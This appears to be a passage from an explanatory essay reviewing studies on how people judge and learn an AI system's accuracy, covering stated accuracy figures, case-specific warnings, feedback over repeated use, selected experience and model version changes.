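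That conclusion is probably too strong, because people agree more often with a more accurate AI even if they ignore it. Without help, people in this study judged about 56% of faces correctly. Someone with that accuracy who ignored the AI, and whose errors were unrelated to its errors, would agree with the 60% accurate AI on about 51% of faces and the 90% accurate one on about 55%. More than half of the observed difference could therefore arise without anyone noticing how good the AI was. Even people who knew their AI was 90% accurate got only 65% of faces right, so knowing its accuracy still left most of its potential benefit unused.

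Making the figure easier to understand may not be enough either. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that familiar analogies could help people understand stated accuracy, but that better understanding didn't necessarily lead them to rely on the system more appropriately. Another option is to show the model's confidence in each prediction. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) found that confidence affected how accurate people thought a model was, but that the model's stated and observed accuracy generally had more influence on whether they followed it.

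### Telling participants where the system fails

People can't tell from a single accuracy figure which decisions to question. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* tested warnings about particular kinds of case. Participants identified birds, satellite images or fake hotel reviews with help from a mock AI. Some also saw a warning whenever a case belonged to one of two groups on which the AI did badly, such as two similar kinds of woodpecker. The warning gave the AI's accuracy on such cases, or how often it confused the two kinds.

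Participants had heard that the AI was 90% accurate, but it got only 22 of their 30 cases right (73%), making eight errors instead of the expected three. The researchers had taken ten of the cases from the two weak groups, where the AI was right on 40% of one group and 20% of the other. It was right on 95% of the remaining cases. By the weighted formula, the AI would have been 90% accurate if the two groups, in equal numbers, had made up about 8% of the cases, but they made up a third of those in the experiment.

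On the reviews and the birds, participants who got the AI's advice with warnings were significantly more accurate than people working without AI. The advice alone didn't significantly improve accuracy on either task. However, the difference between advice with warnings and advice without them wasn't significant, and each group had only about 25 people. On the satellite images, people were already about 90% accurate without help, and neither form of help made a significant difference.

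The warnings helped in different ways. With the woodpeckers, they stopped participants from following the AI's mistakes. With the reviews, participants improved on the cases without warnings, where they could follow a more reliable AI. They did no better on the cases with warnings, perhaps because knowing that the AI was probably wrong didn't help them spot a fake. Participants' ratings of how much they trusted the AI didn't change significantly on any task, so a study that measured only trust would have missed these effects.

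This approach suits a system whose hard and routine cases are easy to tell apart. Each case could carry a note with the system's record on cases of that type, such as 60% correct on hard cases or one error in 300 routine ones. Participants would then have the figure that applies to the decision in front of them without working it out from a set padded with routine cases.

Ventura and colleagues tested a more general kind of disclosure with 418 people in the UK. For each of 15 images of skin lesions, participants rated how much they trusted an AI's prediction and how accurate they thought it was. Beforehand, one group saw no example predictions, and three others saw two confident ones, two unconfident ones, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's prediction.

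According to the abstract, only this last disclosure reliably affected how well people's ratings of individual cases matched the AI's real performance. The detailed results are weaker. Ventura and colleagues compared the ratings with six measures of performance. The group that learned about the limitation differed significantly from the group that saw no examples on three measures for trust and four for estimated accuracy, and Ventura and colleagues call the differences between these groups inconsistent. Whether people saw two confident predictions or two unconfident ones made no significant difference, which casts some doubt on the idea that a few good examples can correct an impression.

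Ventura and colleagues also conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. Each person saw one of five sets of 15 images, and the set explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between people's trust and the AI's performance, compared with about 3% for the introduction. But the AI's performance differed between sets, so the gap would have varied even if everyone had rated every prediction at 70%. In the trust ratings themselves, the set explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction another 5.4%, so the two mattered about equally.

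Participants in this study also could not count the AI's errors, because they were laypeople and only the researchers knew which lesions were cancerous. If the researchers had added 20 routine images and the AI had classified them all correctly, participants would not have known. In a task like this, adding routine cases can't show participants that a system handles them well unless the researchers also show them the diagnoses.

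## What repeated use over time adds

A doctor who works with an AI system every day sees far more of its decisions than any study participant. If she sees 20 cases a day and 19 are routine, she will see 3,000 routine cases in seven or eight months, which is enough to confirm an error rate below one in 1,000. Experience could therefore supply the evidence about routine competence that a set of hard cases leaves out.

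For a user to learn about the system through repeated use, the cases she sees must be a fair sample of those it handles, she must find out whether its decisions were right, and the system must stay the same while she learns. An experimenter can arrange all three conditions, but any of them can fail in everyday use.

### Sixty decisions with feedback

Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether practice corrects the mistaken expectations they had found in their other experiments with mathematics problems. People solved 78% of the problems in an easy set and 23% in a hard set, while ChatGPT solved 66% in each. The best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to ChatGPT.

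Participants worked through 60 problems, 30 from each set, in random order, with a coloured border showing which set each problem came from. For each problem, they chose either a random person or the AI, saw whether their pick had solved it, and earned three cents if it had. At the end, they chose a person or the AI for ten more problems of each type, with up to $2 at stake.

For 59 participants, the AI was "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and appeared to type out its answers. For the other 58, it was a "black box", described without reference to a human being. In the Morgan group, 34% chose the AI for everything and 55% chose the best split, compared with 15% and 73% in the black-box group.

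Participants also estimated success rates before and after the 60 decisions:

| | Real rate | Morgan group, before | Morgan group, after | Black-box group, before | Black-box group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on easy problems | 66% | 89% | 71% | 75% | 61% |
| AI on hard problems | 66% | 79% | 70% | 63% | 65% |
| People on easy problems | 78% | 75% | 72% | 74% | 69% |
| People on hard problems | 23% | 53% | 48% | 49% | 42% |

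The Morgan group's estimate of the AI's performance on easy problems improved from 23 points too high to five points too high. But the group also underestimated people's performance on those problems by six points. Together, these errors made people's real 12-point advantage look like one point, and many participants chose wrongly.

### Why feedback didn't remove the error

Dreyfuss and Raux explain the error with a model of someone who fully projects human difficulty onto the AI. She learns how able the AI is from its results, but never questions her assumption that whoever is better at hard problems is also better at easy ones.

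In the simple single-ability formula, if people have an ability of 0, their success rates fix the difficulty of the two sets. An ability of about 0.9 then best fits an AI that solves 66% of each set, which implies that it solves about 90% of easy problems and 42% of hard ones. Both figures are higher than people's, so she would give the AI every problem. Thousands more results wouldn't help, because she would fit the same ability to them.

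Real participants were less rigid. More than half of each group chose the best split, and the Morgan group's final estimates of 71% and 70% were far from 90% and 42%. In an earlier sample of 309 people, those who expected Morgan to do 10 points better on easy problems also expected it to do about 4.5 points better on hard ones. By the end, the second figure had fallen to 2.6 points, so practice weakened the assumption of a single ability but didn't remove it.

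Chance may also explain some of the wrong choices. The average participant in the Morgan group gave the AI 14 easy problems and people the other 16. With so few results, there is nearly a one-in-four chance that a solver with a 66% success rate will look better than one with a 78% rate. However, the black-box group gave the AI only about ten easy problems and still chose better. The difference between the groups in choosing the AI for everything also stayed at about 20 points when Dreyfuss and Raux allowed for participants' starting beliefs.

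The benefit of the black box was less clear in the earlier sample, where it also reduced the share of people who used the AI for everything but didn't increase the share who chose the best split. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants had misjudged which set was harder for people, so for the second sample they labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school". They also picked the success rates to make overuse of the AI likely, so 34% is not an estimate of how common overuse is elsewhere.

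### How far one result should change an opinion

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, compared people's changing beliefs with a mathematical benchmark. If someone's current estimate of an AI's accuracy is m, one more result should change it by

(result − m)/(n₀ + t)

where the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and t is the number of results she has seen, including this one. The remaining term, n₀, is the strength of her starting belief, expressed as a number of imaginary earlier results. If she starts at 80% with an n₀ of 10, a first failure should lower her estimate by about seven points and a first success should raise it by about two.

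The 240 participants did ten trials of each of three tasks with a simulated AI, which was right on 30% of grammar checks, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about pictures. After every trial, they saw the AI's answer and the correct one, even if they had chosen to answer themselves. The researchers estimated n₀ by asking each participant what she would believe after one more success and after one more failure.

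Participants changed their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far as the benchmark required. In the example above, ten grammar checks with three successes should lower an estimate from 80% to 55%. Someone who adjusted half as far would still estimate about 68%, more than twice the true figure.

Participants' beliefs about the AI also carried over from task to task. A participant who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next with an estimate three to four points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as a departure from rational behaviour, which seems too strict, because failures in one task are some evidence about a system's general quality. But the AI's accuracy differed so much between tasks here that beliefs formed in one were a poor guide to the next. Similarly, a user who has mostly given an AI hard work may misjudge how well it does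 routine work.

### Trust after each success and failure

Other researchers have asked people after every trial how much they trust a system. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) had 75 participants study a series of pictures and then take 40 tests, each asking which of two pictures they had seen. In each test, participants chose a picture, saw an automated aid's recommendation, made a final choice, learned whether it was correct, and then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time.

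A correct recommendation raised trust by between 1.2 and 1.9 points on average, and a wrong one lowered it by between 3.7 and 5.0, so it took about three successes to make up for one failure. The benchmark formula gives a similar ratio. By that formula, someone who thinks an aid is right 75% of the time should lower her estimate three times as much after a failure as she raises it after a success. If she thought it was right 99% of the time, as people might expect on routine cases, a failure should count for 99 times as much. The comparison is rough because a trust rating isn't an estimate of accuracy, but it shows that a strong reaction to failure can be reasonable.

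Some of the other differences are harder to justify. When participants had first chosen correctly and the aid then gave a wrong recommendation, trust fell by 5.0 points if they followed it and 3.7 if they ignored it, even though the aid had made the same kind of mistake in both cases.

Trust also rose more when the aid corrected a participant's mistake (1.9 points) than when it agreed with a correct answer (1.2 points). On routine cases, the user and the system will usually both be right, so each routine success probably adds little trust. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a review of research on repeated interaction, describes a related argument that changes in trust depend on users' expectations as well as on outcomes.

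After 40 trials, average trust was 56.6 for the aid with 70% reliability, 73.8 for the one with 80% and 81.6 for the one with 90%. On average, then, participants trusted the more reliable aids more. Individuals varied widely, especially with the least reliable aid, where the standard deviation was about 26 points. Yang and colleagues found that reliability didn't significantly affect how people reacted to any one success or failure. Trust in the less reliable aids ended lower because they failed more often.

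### The timing of an error

If a system isn't changing, the order of its successes and failures provides no information about its accuracy. Order can still affect trust, as Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) found in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*. Their 364 participants played the role of a military operator or a social-media moderator and watched an AI classify 14 images. Some saw it make no errors, while the rest saw it make one false alarm, on the first image, the last image or one in between. Other people had already rated the severity of the false alarms.

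Two groups each saw 13 correct classifications and one mistake, which came on the last image. Average trust was 2.72 out of five when the mistake was severe and 3.35 when it was minor. Timing alone made less difference. Trust averaged 3.11 after an error on the first image and 3.01 after one on the last.

The comparisons between individual groups were significant only in the military setting. When Freel and colleagues left out the groups that saw no errors, the evidence that a late error did more harm when severe also weakened (p = 0.08). Participants rated their trust once, soon after the last image, so trust might have recovered after another 14 correct classifications. But a study with a few hard cases may end without further cases to repair the impression left by the last one.

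### Using a system without learning whether it was right

All these participants received feedback or could see the errors for themselves. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens without feedback. In their first experiment, which did include feedback, 123 students answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability. The students then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer.

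In the first four conversations, the model argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student, and students saw the correct answer after each one. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer. It persuaded 95% of the students for whom it had always been right, 80% of those for whom it had been right half the time, and 61% of those for whom it had always been wrong. The last figure is high for an adviser that had been wrong all four times, perhaps because students had felt unsure about the fifth question.

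In a summary of four experiments, Jones and colleagues report that people who received feedback followed a consistently helpful model 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers describe the two models as equally persuasive. People had chances to notice contradictions or weak arguments during the conversations, but these were apparently not enough for them to tell the two models apart.

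Jones and colleagues argue that feedback is often missing in ordinary life. People tend to ask AI systems about things they don't know, so they have trouble noticing mistakes. The results of financial or career advice may take years to appear, and a failed job application can have many causes besides a bad cover letter. Some questions, such as those about personal relationships, may never have a clear answer.

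The problem may be smaller for routine cases. The questions in these experiments were so hard that a separate group of students got only 47% of them right, slightly fewer than guessing would have given. A competent user can recognise a wrong answer to a routine question as soon as she reads it. But people often hand over routine work so that they don't have to read the answers. If a manager checks one invoice in 50, chosen at random, she will find only about one in 50 of the system's errors.

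### Experience as a selected sample

Users also choose much of what they see. Suppose 100 office workers try a system that gets 90% of routine letters right, and each stops using it for good if it gets any of her first three letters wrong. About 27 will stop and never see the later successes that might have changed their minds. Researchers call this the hot stove effect, after a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too.

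In the model by Dreyfuss and Raux, too, a decision not to use AI at all can last indefinitely, however good the AI is, because it produces no results that could contradict the person's low opinion of it. Someone who trusts the AI too much keeps using it, and so keeps producing evidence against her view. If she gets feedback, experience should therefore correct too much trust more easily than too little.

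The 60-decision experiment may show a trace of this effect. The AI failed on about 33% of all the easy problems that the black-box group gave it, but the average participant in that group saw it fail on 38% of theirs. The second figure would be higher if people who saw early failures then gave the AI fewer easy problems, though a gap this small could also be chance. The table of estimates shows a lack of experience more clearly. Both groups still greatly overestimated how well people did on hard problems, and they had given people only about eight or nine of the 30.

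Sometimes an organisation selects the cases instead. The ranger who reviews only the pictures that an AI defers on could do so for years and learn nothing about the other 99%. An employer that uses AI to screen job applications can see how well its hires perform, but not whether the AI wrongly rejected someone. More experience of this kind makes people surer about the cases they see, and they may then assume that those cases represent all the others.

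Random checks would solve much of this problem. If the camera-trap system also sent the ranger a small random sample of the pictures it had classified on its own, without telling her which ones they were, she would gradually learn how accurate it was on such pictures. She would have to judge them correctly herself, but that is easier when they are routine.

### Studies lasting weeks or months

Sixty decisions take about 15 minutes, and people may behave differently after months of use. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that researchers usually measure reliance and trust immediately after people use a system, so their conclusions apply to a single session. It also describes two longer studies. Kahr and colleagues followed logistics professionals at work and found that they came to trust an AI over time even though they recognised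 its imperfections. Riedl and Bogert tracked chess players who could get feedback from an AI and found that whether they improved depended on how they chose to engage with it.

The logistics study is good evidence that trust can survive visible errors, but growing trust doesn't necessarily mean people's beliefs are becoming more accurate. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) explains that trust is well calibrated when the system's trustworthiness causes it. But researchers often measure both calibration and reliance by how frequently people follow the system's predictions.

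An employee might accept 70% of a system's suggestions in January and 95% in June. She may have learned that it is nearly always right, or she may have become too busy to check, and the June figure would be the same either way. In the 60-decision experiment, the Morgan group's estimate of the AI's performance on easy problems fell by 18 points and became much more accurate. A researcher who measured only trust might have mistaken the drop for a bad result.

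*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves and tentatively suggests that their trust in AI on complex technical tasks may have outgrown their ability to check its work. This may not apply to routine cases, where people have less trouble judging an answer.

A long-term study could test routine competence more directly by asking users every month how often they think the system errs on routine cases and on hard ones, then comparing their answers with an audit of both. Estimates that moved towards the audited rates would show that users were learning, while a rise in reliance alone might only mean they were getting used to the system.

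### When the system changes

Most of what people learn about a human colleague over the years stays useful, because she will probably work next month much as she did last month, but an AI system can change overnight. OpenAI has already phased out GPT-4.5, the model Jones and colleagues used, so anyone who had learned its strengths and weaknesses has had to start again with another model.

Under the benchmark formula, the effect of an error after such a change depends heavily on how relevant users consider their earlier experience. Suppose a user has seen 3,000 correct routine decisions in a row when a new version arrives, and its first decision is wrong. Her estimate of its accuracy will fall by only about 0.03 percentage points if she counts all her earlier experience as evidence about the new version, but by about nine points if she treats that experience as equivalent to ten results.

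She doesn't know how similar the two versions are, so neither reaction is clearly right. Recent results deserve more weight when a system may have changed, so it isn't always a mistake to react strongly to a late error. But a new version that does better on hard cases could still do worse on some routine ones, and a few weeks of use might not reveal this.

An organisation can test each new version before anyone relies on it by keeping a few hundred routine cases with known answers and running the version on them. It would need to add recent cases from time to time, because the work changes too. For example, after a hospital buys a new scanner, its routine images may no longer look like last year's.
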